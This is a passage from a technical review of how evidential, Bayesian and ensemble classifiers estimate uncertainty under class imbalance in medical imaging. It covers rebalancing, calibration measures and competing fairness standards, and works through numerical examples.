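The ideal network treats both signs as if it had been trained on ten patients with each. If the hospital collected ten times as much data, the uncertainty mass from counting would fall to about a tenth, while the EDL figure would stay at 0.167.

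The common class gets more evidence here only because its probability is higher. It gets 9.96 units for patients with sign B, while the rare class gets 6 for patients with sign A. The evidence for the true class averages 3.6 units across all rare cases and 9.9 across all common ones. This network is unfair by Chen and colleagues' standard, even though it has learned every probability exactly. A gap in evidence alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned less about the rare class.

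Rebalancing the loss doesn't make the uncertainty score depend on the amount of data either. If developers average a loss in this family within each class, as Xia and colleagues do, the ideal parameters become about (10.9, 1.1) for sign A and (3.9, 8.1) for sign B. This shifts evidence towards the rare class, but both totals are still 12. A larger prior for the rare class would add the same amount to every case, so both signs would still have the same uncertainty mass.

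Scores based on entropy do differ between signs A and B, but the differences come from the class probabilities, not from the amount of data. The differential entropy, which is lower when the Dirichlet distribution is more concentrated, is −0.58 for sign A and −1.45 for sign B. Mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the possible predictions, is 0.040 for sign A and 0.035 for sign B. If a third sign appeared in only ten patients and also indicated the rare disease with 60% probability, its ideal parameters would be (7, 5), and every score would be the same as for sign A.

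Shen and colleagues checked this on real data by training evidential deep learning (EDL) networks on samples of different sizes. Accuracy on new cases rose with sample size, but the average mutual information hardly changed. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which is ambiguity in the data, varied with λ, although that ambiguity cannot depend on a setting the developer chooses.

The ideal uncertainty mass depends heavily on the choice of λ. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.0001, which correspond to ν from 10 to 10,000. With ten classes and a prior of 1, the ideal uncertainty mass for a familiar image is 0.5 when ν is 10 and 0.001 when ν is 10,000. A small ν also limits confidence. When ν is 10, even an image that certainly belongs to one class gets a confidence of only 55% (11/20), which may help explain why evidential networks are often underconfident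 on common classes.

The theorem also covers a loss based on squared error, like the one in Sensoy and colleagues' original EDL. The ideal output again does not depend on sample size, but it has no simple formula. The loss does not exactly match the original, because Shen and colleagues regularise the evidence for every class, while Sensoy and colleagues penalise only the evidence for incorrect classes.

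### Evidence without a regulariser

The theorem does not apply directly to FAML, because the loss given in Chen and colleagues' paper has no term that pulls the distribution towards the prior. It contains the averaged cross-entropy, the penalty for uneven evidence and the term that aligns the data views.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, analysed losses without a regulariser. They prove that the averaged cross-entropy is lowest when the distribution collapses to a single set of probabilities, so evidence grows without limit. When they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 cases, the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. FAML's fairness penalty discourages differences between classes but not growth that is equal across them. The amount of evidence therefore depends partly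 on how long the developers train the network, unless something else in the implementation limits it.

Jürgens and colleagues also propose a standard for judging epistemic uncertainty, which is how much the predictions for a case would vary if an ordinary network were trained separately on many new training sets of the same size. This spread measures how much uncertainty comes from having limited data. In the 10,000-case example, we can calculate it from the number of patients with each sign and compare it with the ideal EDL output.

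| Standard deviation of the rare-class probability | Sign A | Sign B |
|---|---|---|
| Across new training sets | 4.9 points | 0.06 points |
| In the ideal EDL distribution, ν = 10 | 13.7 points | 7.8 points |

EDL overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 3 for sign A and more than 100 for sign B. A larger ν would narrow both distributions, but no single value would correct the uncertainty for both signs.

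In a simulation with one input variable and two classes, Jürgens and colleagues retrained an ordinary network on 100 fresh samples and compared the spread of its predictions with that of evidential deep learning (EDL). When EDL was trained by averaging the loss over its predicted distribution, it showed almost no spread without a regulariser. Adding a regulariser widened the spread, but it still did not match the retrained network's, particularly for inputs where there were no training data. The mismatch remained large for regulariser weights (λ) between 0 and 0.5.

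Their general theorem about regularised losses is weaker than this result. For any population, there is some λ for which EDL's distribution differs from the standard in at least one case. The regulariser in effect sets an "uncertainty budget" for the training cases, and a small enough λ makes that budget too small. EDL therefore can't be guaranteed to match the standard for every λ, but the theorem doesn't rule out finding a good λ for a particular application.

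### Why evidential scores can still rank cases usefully

Jürgens and colleagues accept that many tasks need only a correct ranking of cases, and suggest that this explains EDL's good results in detecting images unlike the training data.

Shen and colleagues explain more specifically that training pushes the total evidence on familiar images towards ν but doesn't require the same total on unfamiliar ones. If the total is lower on unfamiliar images, it can be used to detect them, much as existing detectors use the overall size of a network's raw scores. On CIFAR-10, smaller values of λ, which widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, always improved detection. The same mechanism could flag a rare lesion that looks like nothing else in the training data, but there is no reason to expect it to flag a dermatofibroma that looks like a nevus.

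Recent results on imbalanced data support the defence. *Courtroom Analogy* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) compared eight methods, most of them versions of EDL, on CIFAR-10 with 100 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. It measured how well each method detected misclassifications by the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale of 0 to 100, where a random ranking scores about the same as the classifier's accuracy. Every method did better than random. The paper's own method, MoDEX, scored 91.9 with 71.5% accuracy, and the best of the others scored 86.0 with 63.7% accuracy.

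For this test, however, they ranked cases by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which they treat as aleatoric uncertainty, so a good result doesn't show that the total evidence measures knowledge. Their test with unfamiliar images is more relevant because it uses the spread of the distribution over class probabilities. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, MoDEX scored 76.5 and the best other method scored 70.2. A random ranking would score about 50.

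Such averages can hide confident errors on rare classes. In one of the paper's examples, human annotators partly confused a photograph of a ship, a rare class, with an aeroplane, a common one. Plain EDL concentrated its evidence on the aeroplane and gave a confident wrong answer. This is a single, selected image, but a referral rule needs to catch this kind of error.

Shen and colleagues restore variation between networks by training several on different random subsets of the data. They then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. This method requires extra training, but the final network needs only one pass per case, and its epistemic uncertainty behaves as the definition requires. Methods of this kind also detected errors and unfamiliar images better than standard EDL, especially on CIFAR-100. The approach should suit rare classes, since random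 subsets differ most in what they contain about a class with few examples. But the networks could still give the same wrong answer if imbalance biases all of them in the same direction.

### Class imbalance in two genomic tasks

Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, tested how Bayesian neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of ten networks respond to class imbalance. Their uncertainty score is the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability across 100 random passes or across the ensemble's members. They trained each method on balanced and on imbalanced data, tested both versions on the same balanced test set, and repeated the experiment with five random splits.

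Saran and colleagues created imbalance differently in the two tasks. In one, a network predicts which of three proteins (MBNL1, PUM2 or QKI) binds to a short stretch of RNA. They added many examples of MBNL1 and some of PUM2 but left QKI almost unchanged. In the other, a network identifies four types of bone marrow cell. They cut the number of erythroblasts, which are immature red blood cells, from 2,673 to 587 and added examples of the other types.

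The table shows how median uncertainty changed when the training data became imbalanced, grouped by predicted class and averaged over the five splits. The scale is logarithmic, so +1 means uncertainty doubled and −1 means it halved.

| Class | Training examples | Bayesian network | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QKI | 816 to 825 | +4.6 | +6.7 | −2.0 |
| PUM2 | up 2.8 times, to 2,504 | +0.9 | +1.1 | −6.4 |
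| MBNL1 | up 10.2 times, to 9,063 | −1.5 | −2.7 | −10.5 |
| Erythroblasts | 2,673 to 587 | +5.6 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| Activated CD4+ T cells | up, to 3,487 | +2.4 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Natural killer cells | up, to 4,515 | +1.1 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| CD14+ monocytes | up, to 7,444 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −3.8 |

The Bayesian network became much more uncertain about the under-represented class in all five splits of both tasks. Its uncertainty rose about 24-fold for QKI and nearly 50-fold for Erythroblasts. Monte Carlo dropout also became more uncertain about the under-represented class on the RNA data, but not on the cell data. The ensemble became more confident about every protein, including QKI. Saran and colleagues conclude that Bayesian networks respond most consistently to imbalance, but take longer to train and need more tuning.

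It is less clear that the Bayesian network was responding to a lack of data. It had as many examples of QKI as before, so a score that depended only on the number of examples should hardly have changed. But QKI's share of the training data fell from about a third to 7%. In the cell data, the network also became more uncertain about activated T cells and natural killer cells, although it had more examples of both. Only the Erythroblasts lost examples, and their share fell at the same time. Separating the two explanations would require changing the number of examples while keeping the class proportions fixed.

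The ensemble's growing confidence on the RNA data might be partly justified, although Saran and colleagues regard it as a failure because they expect imbalance to raise uncertainty. The imbalanced training set was almost five times as large as the balanced one. More data should reduce epistemic uncertainty, and examples of one protein may help a network learn features useful for the others.

The results also depend on how cases are grouped. Uncertainty rose by 1.2 units among cells that the ensemble classified as Erythroblasts, but the spread in the Erythroblast probability fell by 1.6 units across all test cells. The first figure matters more to a clinician because a referral rule acts on the predicted class.

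The scale of the scores also makes it hard to set a threshold. On the cell data, Monte Carlo dropout was right about 98% to 99% of the time, but its typical standard deviation was 0.14 to 0.22, so it gave nearly every cell a high uncertainty score. The classifier had only ten units in each layer, which may be why randomly switching off 30% of them changed the predictions so much. The Bayesian network's typical score on balanced data was below 0.001, so even a 50-fold increase could leave many Erythroblasts below a threshold of 0.1.

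The Bayesian network's score also rose when labels were wrong. On simulated DNA data with six equally large classes, Saran and colleagues swapped half the labels of two classes without changing the number of examples. The median score for predictions of those classes rose by 6.1 and 4.5 units, about as much as it did for Erythroblasts. They acknowledge that this rise is not by itself the correct response to label noise, which is a form of aleatoric uncertainty. A hospital therefore can't tell from a high score whether to collect more examples or check the labels it has.

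In a more realistic task with 27 proteins, a Bayesian network's uncertainty was indeed higher for classes with fewer training sequences, which ranged in size from 148 to 7,354 sequences. Median uncertainty for the five smallest classes was 57 times that for the five largest, and the rank correlation between class size and uncertainty was −0.59. Class size was not the only influence, since the network confused proteins from the same molecular complex about three times as often as expected.

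Keeping only predictions with a standard deviation below 0.1 retained 65% of them and raised average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks true cases above others, from 0.20 to 0.22. For PAPD5, the rarest protein, 12 of the 24 test sequences passed this filter. Average precision for PAPD5 was 0.01 before filtering and 0.02 after, so the network probably assigned most of those 12 sequences to other proteins and did so with low uncertainty. An uncertainty score can therefore be higher for rare classes overall and still miss many confident errors on them.

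### Splitting epistemic uncertainty by class

A single uncertainty score doesn't show which classes the uncertainty is between. The same score could reflect uncertainty between two benign lesions, which may need no action, or between a mole and a melanoma, which does need action.

Yoon and Kim's MoDEX addresses this by giving each class its own expert. Each expert starts from the same shared evidence, adds extra evidence for its own class, and produces a Dirichlet distribution. The network then combines the experts with weights that depend on the case. The variance of the combined distribution splits into two parts:

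total uncertainty = disagreement between experts + average uncertainty within experts

Conflicting evidence and weak evidence get separate scores. Disagreement between experts is large when one strongly favours ship and another strongly favours aeroplane, while uncertainty within experts is large when every expert has little evidence. However, the detection results don't show whether either score falls as a class gains training examples.

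Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide the uncertainty among the classes themselves. Their method works with any set of repeated predictions, such as those from an ensemble. For class k, let μₖ be the average probability and σₖ² its variance across the predictions. The class's contribution is

Cₖ = σₖ² / (2μₖ)

The formula approximates mutual information by adding up a contribution from each class. Entropy curves more sharply near a probability of zero, with a curvature of 1/p, so a small change in a probability contributes more when that probability is small.

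The raw variance can never exceed μₖ(1 − μₖ), so it is always small for a class with a low average probability. Dividing by the average probability corrects for this. Suppose four networks give a lesion a 0% probability of being a dermatofibroma and a fifth gives it 5%. The average is 1% and the variance is only 0.0005, but Cₖ for dermatofibroma is 0.025. If nevus is the only alternative, its probability has the same variance but an average of 99%, so its Cₖ is only 0.00025.

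With two classes, the variances of the predicted probabilities are always equal because the probabilities sum to 1. The split between the classes then depends only on their average probabilities, and the less likely class always gets the larger share. A high contribution from a rare class is therefore partly a result of the formula and does not by itself show that the class had too few examples.

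Toure and Stephens pooled 39,970 retinal photographs from collections used to grade diabetic eye disease. They trained a Bayesian network to assign four grades of severity, the upper two of which need treatment, and tested its uncertainty score on 7,948 held-out photographs. They referred cases in order of uncertainty and measured the miss rate, which is the share of remaining patients needing treatment whom the network had classed as safe. The table gives the miss rate averaged over all referral levels and the rate when the system keeps 80% of cases.

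| Score used for referral | Average miss rate | Miss rate, 80% of cases kept |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the predicted probabilities | 0.604 | 40.1% |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 33.9% |
| Raw variance, sum over the two severe grades | 0.650 | 40.9% |
| Cₖ, higher of the two severe grades | 0.285 | 30.2% |

Basing referrals on uncertainty about the severe grades clearly helped, but only when the variance was divided by the average probability. Without that division, variance for the same grades did worse than entropy. The most severe grade had an average probability of about 6%, so its variance was usually small however uncertain the network was. Even with the best score, the network misclassified 30% of the patients with severe disease whom it didn't refer.

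The approximation is least reliable for the most severe grade, where it matters most. Toure and Stephens check it by measuring how lopsided the repeated predictions are, and treat it as reliable when the value is below 0.3. More than 94% of the images in the two mild grades passed, compared with 63% of those in the most severe grade. The dermatofibroma example would fail, with a value of 0.8, because a single network accounts for all the disagreement.

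The ranking of scores also depended on how Toure and Stephens generated the repeated predictions. With Monte Carlo dropout, Cₖ lost almost all of its advantage over mutual information, and their average miss rates were 0.419 and 0.425 respectively. A related score, which rises only when probability shifts between a mild and a severe grade from one prediction to another, had a miss rate of 0.197. It also had the lowest miss rate for an ensemble of five networks, at 0.223.

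The training method similarly affected how the scores responded to label noise. When Toure and Stephens trained whole Bayesian networks on images with up to half of the labels randomised, the sum of the Cₖ values hardly rose compared with aleatoric uncertainty. When they trained only a Bayesian final layer on a fixed, pre-trained network, the sum rose by 0.8% to 2.0% for every 1% rise in aleatoric uncertainty. The same formula can therefore distinguish a lack of knowledge from noisy labels in one network but not in another.

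## Whether rebalancing repairs or damages confidence

Published results on rebalancing seem to contradict each other. *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data* (Wallace and Dahabreh, 2012) found that models trained on imbalanced data underestimated the rare-class probability of rare cases, and that training on balanced samples largely fixed this. The clinical studies, however, found that resampling made those probabilities too high. Xia and colleagues halved the calibration error of a skin-lesion classifier by oversampling.

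Some of the conflict comes from studies that never measured calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 experimental studies of SMOTE and related methods, and none reported calibration. These studies may show that resampling helps a model recognise rare cases, but they are not evidence against the finding that it distorts probabilities. The review also describes a comparison of 1,566 prediction models from four health databases, in which random resampling generally did not raise the AUC and led models to overestimate risks.

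### Brier scores for each true class

Wallace and Dahabreh measure the problem by computing the Brier score separately for each true class. If p is the predicted probability of the rare class, the two scores are

rare-class Brier score = average of (1 − p)² over the rare cases

common-class Brier score = average of p² over the common cases

*Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (2021) gives the example of a model that assigns every patient a zero probability of illness when one in 100 is ill. Its Brier score over all patients is only 0.01, but its score on the ill patients is 1, the worst possible.

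Wallace and Dahabreh propose drawing many balanced samples of the training data, calibrating a model on each, and averaging the models' predictions. A single undersampled training set discards most of the common cases, but different samples keep different ones, so the average draws on much more of the data. They report that this drastically improved results for rare cases without greatly affecting overall calibration.

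Averaging makes the estimates steadier, but each model still learns probabilities as if the classes were equally common. The table shows the effect in the earlier example of 10,000 cases, where 60 of the 100 rare cases have sign A and 40 have sign B.

| | Original probabilities | Probabilities for equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rare class, sign A | 60% | 99.3% |
| Probability of the rare class, sign B | 0.4% | 28.7% |
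| Rare-class Brier score | 0.493 | 0.204 |
| Common-class Brier score | 0.0015 | 0.086 |
| Sum of the two | 0.494 | 0.289 |
| Ordinary Brier score | 0.006 | 0.087 |

The original probabilities are exactly right for this hospital, yet their rare-class score is poor. Rebalancing improves that score, cutting it by more than half, but worsens the ordinary score, making it about 14 times as high. The ordinary score would worsen much less if the classes hardly overlapped, because nearly all the probabilities would stay close to 0% or 100%. That may be why Wallace and Dahabreh saw little change in overall calibration.

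Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025), in *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class*, argue that *Improving class probability estimates for imbalanced data*, the 2014 journal version of Wallace and Dahabreh's work, mainly shows that the estimated probabilities for rare cases were small, not that they were too small. In one of their simulations, the event had an average probability of about 0.2%, and none of the million cases had a probability above 6%. Even a model that predicted every true probability exactly would have a rare-class Brier score of at least 0.88.

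Wallace and Dahabreh also cite a known bias in logistic regression, which underestimates the probability of rare events in small samples. Phelps and colleagues calculate that with 500 cases, 2% of them rare, this bias lowers the log odds by about 0.049, which turns a probability of 50% into 48.8%. That is too small to explain why rare cases get very low probabilities.

None of this proves that Wallace and Dahabreh's models were well calibrated. Models can underestimate the probability of rare classes, as Zhu and colleagues' networks did, but demonstrating this requires a test that doesn't group cases by their true class.

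### Why sorting by outcome misleads

Forecasters have studied the same problem outside machine learning. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulates one forecaster who makes the best possible prediction of a quantity and another who always adds 2.5 to that prediction. Over all cases, the first has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second 6.96. Among the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors are 2.12 and 1.61, so the forecaster who always exaggerates looks better.

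*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives a simpler example from supermarket sales. Forecasts of average sales are always above zero, so anyone who checks only the items that sold nothing will find every forecast too high, however good the forecasts were. Both papers recommend grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome.

Weighting a score by outcome causes the same problem. Suppose a case belongs to the rare class with probability p, and the score multiplies the squared error by w₁ if the case turns out to be rare and by w₀ if it is common. The prediction with the best expected score is then

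q = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p))

This equals p only if the weights are equal or p is 0 or 1. Adding the two class-specific Brier scores, as the chest X-ray paper suggests, weights each case by the inverse of its class size. The best-scoring prediction for patients with sign B is then 28.7%, although only 0.4% of them have the disease.

Xia and colleagues average their Brier score over classes in this way, so rebalancing can improve it even if the network learns nothing new about any class. The drop from 0.538 to 0.441 after oversampling on skin lesions is therefore weak evidence of better probabilities. Their ECE doesn't have this problem because it pools all the test cases and groups them by confidence.

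Class-specific Brier scores do have the advantage of not depending on the class frequencies of the test set. Prati and Johari (2026) prove in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that a measure in this family is unaffected by class frequencies only if it depends solely on the errors within each class. The original classifier in the table would have a rare-class score of 0.493 whether rare cases made up 1% or 50% of the test data. For the same reason, the score can't show whether the probabilities suit a particular hospital.

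Researchers still sort cases by true class. For example, *MVC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical models that combine images and text, computes the ECE within each true class and averages the results, weighted by class size. This method would give the perfectly calibrated classifier in the 10,000-case example an error of 64 percentage points on the rare class, but a weighted average of only 1.3 points. Sorting by true class can therefore produce an apparent error where there is none, and weighting by class size can make that error barely visible in the average.

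### Natural and balanced test sets

Clinical studies usually use test sets with natural class frequencies, while long-tailed image studies usually use balanced ones. This difference alone can reverse the conclusion about whether rebalancing repairs or damages confidence. The table gives the ECE for the two sets of probabilities in the 10,000-case example.

| Probabilities | Natural test set | Balanced test set |
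|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 points | 32 points |
| Rebalanced | 28 points | 0 points |

Rebalancing ruins calibration on the clinical researcher's test set, as the first column shows, but repairs it on the image researcher's test set in the second. Neither result shows whether rebalancing improved what the model learned.

Chen and Su show the effect on real images. They plotted confidence against accuracy for a network trained on long-tailed data, using both held-out images with the same class frequencies and a balanced test set. The network was more overconfident on the balanced set. For hospitals, the set with the training frequencies is usually more relevant, provided the hospital's patients resemble those in that set.

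The size of the distortion should also depend on how much the data is rebalanced. Liu varied the amount of oversampling for tree models, and calibration got steadily worse as the rare class grew.

### Oversampling that improved calibration on natural data

The difference between test sets doesn't explain Xia and colleagues' results for ordinary softmax networks. They compared each network with two rebalanced versions, one with a weighted loss and one with random oversampling.

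| Data | Training | Average accuracy across classes | ECE | Misclassification AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung sounds | Original | 25.6% | 0.310 | 0.587 |
| Lung sounds | Weighted loss | 40.1% | 0.292 | 0.594 |
| Lung sounds | Oversampling | 40.7% | 0.301 | 0.605 |
| Skin lesions | Original | 61.0% | 0.217 | 0.740 |
| Skin lesions | Weighted loss | 68.9% | 0.159 | 0.784 |
| Skin lesions | Oversampling | 72.7% | 0.110 | 0.801 |
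| Heartbeats | Original | 38.9% | 0.179 | 0.850 |
| Heartbeats | Weighted loss | 71.5% | 0.073 | 0.608 |
| Heartbeats | Oversampling | 71.7% | 0.071 | 0.597 |

Xia and colleagues don't mention balancing their test set of 2,809 skin images, and they couldn't have, because seven equal classes would need 401 images each and HAM10000 has only 115 dermatofibromas. A balanced heartbeat test set would need 100 recordings of the rarest class, but the whole dataset has only about 25. The common classes therefore still dominated the test sets, and oversampling reduced the ECE on them, whereas the clinical studies found the opposite.

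In theory, the weighted loss and oversampling should also produce the same probabilities if the weights are inversely proportional to class size. On skin lesions, however, the weighted loss had an ECE of 0.159 and oversampling had an ECE of 0.110. Calibration must therefore depend on how the networks trained as well as on the class frequencies.

### Overconfidence that rebalancing offsets

The most likely explanation is that the original networks were already badly overconfident. Suppose 80% of lesions with a certain appearance are nevi and the rest are melanomas. HAM10000 has about six nevi for every melanoma, so rebalancing divides the odds of a nevus by six. The table compares the effect on a calibrated network and an overconfident one.

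| Network | Probability of nevus before | Probability of nevus after | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80% | 40% | rises from 0 to 40 points |
| Overconfident | 97% | 84% | falls from 17 to 4 points |

Rebalancing damages the calibrated network, which now predicts melanoma with 60% confidence but is right 20% of the time. The same change brings the overconfident network's confidence close to its accuracy, although the network has learned nothing new about the lesions. The logistic regressions in the clinical studies were close to calibrated before resampling, so they had little overconfidence to offset. Large image networks often have a lot.

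If this is what happened on the skin images, oversampling was an indirect way to lower confidence. Temperature scaling would lower it directly, but Xia and colleagues did not include a temperature-scaled baseline. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so we can't tell from their figures whether the original network was overconfident.

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, explain why overfitting affects rare classes more. They study linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network, when each case has nearly as many measurements as there are training cases. Such a classifier can often use chance patterns to separate its training data perfectly. Training cases that would have fallen on the wrong side are moved to the edge of the margin, the gap between the classes.

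In one simulation with 10,000 cases, 4,000 measurements per case and a rare class making up 15% of cases, more than half of the rare training cases ended up on that edge. The chance patterns don't hold in new cases, and many new rare cases therefore fall on the common class's side. Lyu and colleagues found the same effect in gene-activity data, photographs and film reviews.

Their version of rebalancing gives the rare class a wider margin. For a linear classifier that separates its training data, they prove that this moves the boundary without changing its direction. The classifier still ranks cases in the same order, so its AUC stays the same and a different threshold would work equally well. Under severe imbalance, the benefit depends on how distinct the classes are:

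- If they are very distinct, the classifier recognises almost all rare cases without rebalancing.
- If they are moderately distinct, it misses almost all rare cases without rebalancing and almost none with it.
- If they are barely distinct, no choice of margin does better than guessing.

The results for confidence are less encouraging than these results for errors. In simulations by Lyu and colleagues, the probabilities became less accurate as the rare class shrank, even with the best choice of margins. Some of this decline must come from the rebalancing itself, although they present it as an effect of imbalance. If only 5% of the population belongs to the rare class, a case that is equally typical of both classes has a 5% probability of being rare, but a classifier with balanced margins gives it 50%.

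Rebalancing during training could help a deep network more than a linear classifier, because it can change the features the network learns as well as the boundary. The higher accuracy across classes in Xia and colleagues' experiments doesn't show that the features changed, since moving the boundary also makes a network recognise more rare cases.

### Data splits, model selection and the number of classes

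The split between training and test images could also favour oversampling. HAM10000 contains several photographs of some lesions. *Skin Lesion Diagnosis using Ensembles, Unscaled Multi-Crop Evaluation and Loss Weighting* (2018) kept all photographs of a lesion on the same side of the split. Xia and colleagues mention no such precaution for their skin images. If photographs of one lesion fell in both the training and test sets, a network could recognise the lesion from memory, and oversampling makes rare images easier to memorise.

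The lung-sound results fit this suspicion. Xia and colleagues used an official split that kept each patient's recordings together, and oversampling lowered the ECE only slightly, from 0.310 to 0.301. But the lung sounds are also less imbalanced and harder to classify, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Model selection may have contributed too. Xia and colleagues trained each network for up to 200 passes over the data and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. Accuracy does not measure confidence, which can keep rising after accuracy has levelled off. Accuracy also depends little on rare classes, since recognising every dermatofibroma would raise it by at most 1.1 points on HAM10000. Xia and colleagues may therefore have kept an early version of one network and a late, more overconfident version of another.

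Mustapha and colleagues used a similar rule in their oversampling experiment, stopping training after ten passes without an improvement in accuracy. On imbalanced data, this rule could stop a network before it has learned the rare class, which would make rebalancing look more useful than it is.

The clinical studies predicted one outcome, while the skin data have seven classes. Mustapha and colleagues suggest that imbalance may do more harm with many classes, but they tested only two. How well the inputs separate the classes may matter more than the number of classes. Nevi outnumber dermatofibromas by about 60 to 1, so rebalancing turns a 1% probability of dermatofibroma into about 38%, but a 0.001% probability into only 0.06%. Clear photographs may produce many probabilities this close to zero, while a few clinical measurements usually leave more doubt.

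### Better calibration with worse error detection

On the heartbeat data, oversampling lowered the ECE from 0.179 to 0.071, but the misclassification AUC fell from 0.850 to 0.597, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. One measure can improve while the other worsens. For example, a classifier that gives every case 93% confidence and is right 93% of the time has an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5.

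The AUC can also fall because a classifier has corrected the errors that were easiest to detect. Suppose a network makes 40 errors on 500 recordings. It is more uncertain about 25 of them than about any correct prediction, and the other 15 have an AUC of 0.6. The overall AUC is (25 × 1 + 15 × 0.6) / 40 = 0.85. If rebalancing corrects the 25 uncertain errors and changes nothing else, the AUC drops to about 0.6. The hospital is no worse off, because the 15 hard-to-detect errors were already there and doctors no longer have to catch the other 25.

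This may explain part of the fall, but Xia and colleagues' results with evidential networks suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. Oversampling raised plain EDL's average accuracy across the heartbeat classes from 38.8% to 69.0% but hardly changed its misclassification AUC, which went from 0.843 to 0.848. A weighted loss raised EDL's accuracy less, to 58.5%, and lowered its AUC to 0.622. Xia and colleagues conclude that the rebalanced baselines reduce bias in classification but not in uncertainty. Their figures suggest that the effect also depends on the rebalancing method and the uncertainty score, which was the entropy of the predicted probabilities for the softmax networks and differential entropy for the evidential ones.

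The small test set also adds doubt. Given the class shares, an average accuracy of 38.9% means at least 40 errors among the 500 recordings. At 71.7%, there could be as few as seven, and an AUC based on seven errors has a standard error of more than 0.1. Adding dropout or an ensemble to the oversampled network barely changed the AUC (0.602 and 0.598, respectively), so an unlucky training run is not the cause. But all the networks were tested on the same 500 recordings, and a few unusual recordings could have lowered every score.

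### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out which explanation is right, researchers could train the same network on original and rebalanced versions of one dataset, saving copies at several stages of training. After training, they would correct both networks' probabilities in the same way, first adjusting them for the class frequencies of the test set and then fitting a temperature on held-out data with those frequencies.

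| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Different class frequencies | Converting the probabilities removes the difference in ECE |
| Overconfidence that rebalancing offsets | A difference remains after conversion, and fitting a temperature removes it |
| Better features for rare classes | The rebalanced network still ranks rare cases better after both corrections |
| Model selection | The difference disappears when both networks are chosen by validation loss |
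| Number of classes | The difference changes when the same images are merged into two classes |

More than one row could be true. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) made part of the comparison above on 30 biomedical imaging tasks. It measured calibration while varying the class frequencies of the test data, and tested a correction based on estimated frequencies. The full comparison also needs networks trained with and without rebalancing.

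HAM10000 has too few rare images for such an experiment. CIFAR-10 would suit it better because it has 1,000 test images per class. Researchers could weight those images to imitate a natural or a balanced population, using the same predictions for both. They would also need a balanced training set no larger than the imbalanced one, to separate the effect of class frequencies from that of having fewer images.

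The misclassification AUC should not be the only measure of error detection, because it changes with the kind of errors a network makes. Researchers could also refer each network's most uncertain 10% of cases to doctors, then count the misclassified rare cases that were not referred and the correctly classified rare cases that doctors had to review.

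## Whether rare classes should receive the same uncertainty as common ones

Better experiments could show how rebalancing affects a classifier's confidence, but not what makes an uncertainty score fair. Researchers use at least four standards of fairness.

- Equal evidence: cases of every class get, on average, the same evidence for their true class. Chen and colleagues adopt this standard, and FAML's penalty for uneven evidence serves it.
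- Calibration within each class: confidence matches accuracy among the cases that the classifier assigns to that class.
- Equal coverage: the set of candidate labels contains the true one equally often for every class.
- More uncertainty where data are scarce: Saran and colleagues consider an uncertainty method useful only if class imbalance raises its scores.

These standards conflict in the example of 10,000 patients, where 60 of the 100 patients with sign A and 40 of the 9,900 with sign B have the rare disease. For each standard, the table gives a score that meets it, with 90% coverage as the target for the label sets.

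| Standard | Score | Sign A | Sign B | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal evidence | Uncertainty mass | 0.0007 | 0.0020 | Sign B |
| Calibration | Confidence | 60% | 99.6% | Sign A |
| Equal coverage | Candidate labels | {rare} | {common, rare} | Sign B |
| Scarcity of data | Uncertainty mass from counting cases | 0.020 | 0.0002 | Sign A |

A network with exactly correct probabilities can meet the equal-evidence standard here only if its total of evidence and prior is about 2.8 times as large for sign A as for sign B (2,763 and 1,000 in the table). The 40 rare patients with sign B get almost no evidence for their disease, so the other 60, who have sign A, must get extra to raise the rare class's average to that of the common class. The score then indicates less uncertainty about sign A, which has 100 training cases, than about sign B, which has 9,900, and this contradicts the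 scarcity standard.

Calibration doesn't rule out any of the other three, because a hospital can report a calibrated probability alongside another score. But the hospital still has to decide which score to use when choosing who sees a doctor.

### Equal evidence, for and against

The best argument for equal evidence comes from rare diseases with a distinctive appearance. Suppose a network correctly identifies every dermatofibroma, but with so little evidence that its confidence is 40%. A hospital that reviews every prediction below 80% will recheck all these patients, so they will wait longer than patients with moles even though their diagnoses are just as reliable. Doctors may also learn to disregard the network whenever it predicts something rare. Chen and colleagues make a similar complaint about Her2 tumours. However, 40% confidence in predictions that are always right is also bad calibration,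 so one can object to it without demanding equal evidence.

The argument against equal uncertainty is that the network has less data on rare classes. Suppose 20 training images resemble a new lesion, and all 20 are dermatofibromas, while 2,000 images resemble another lesion, and all 2,000 are nevi. Even if only 86% of lesions like the first were dermatofibromas, a sample of 20 would contain only dermatofibromas about one time in 20. For a sample of 2,000 to contain only nevi equally often, 99.85% of lesions like the second would have to be nevi. If evidence were a count of similar training images, the first lesion would get 20 units and the second 2,000. Making these equal would mean either discarding most of the evidence about nevi or overstating the evidence about dermatofibromas.

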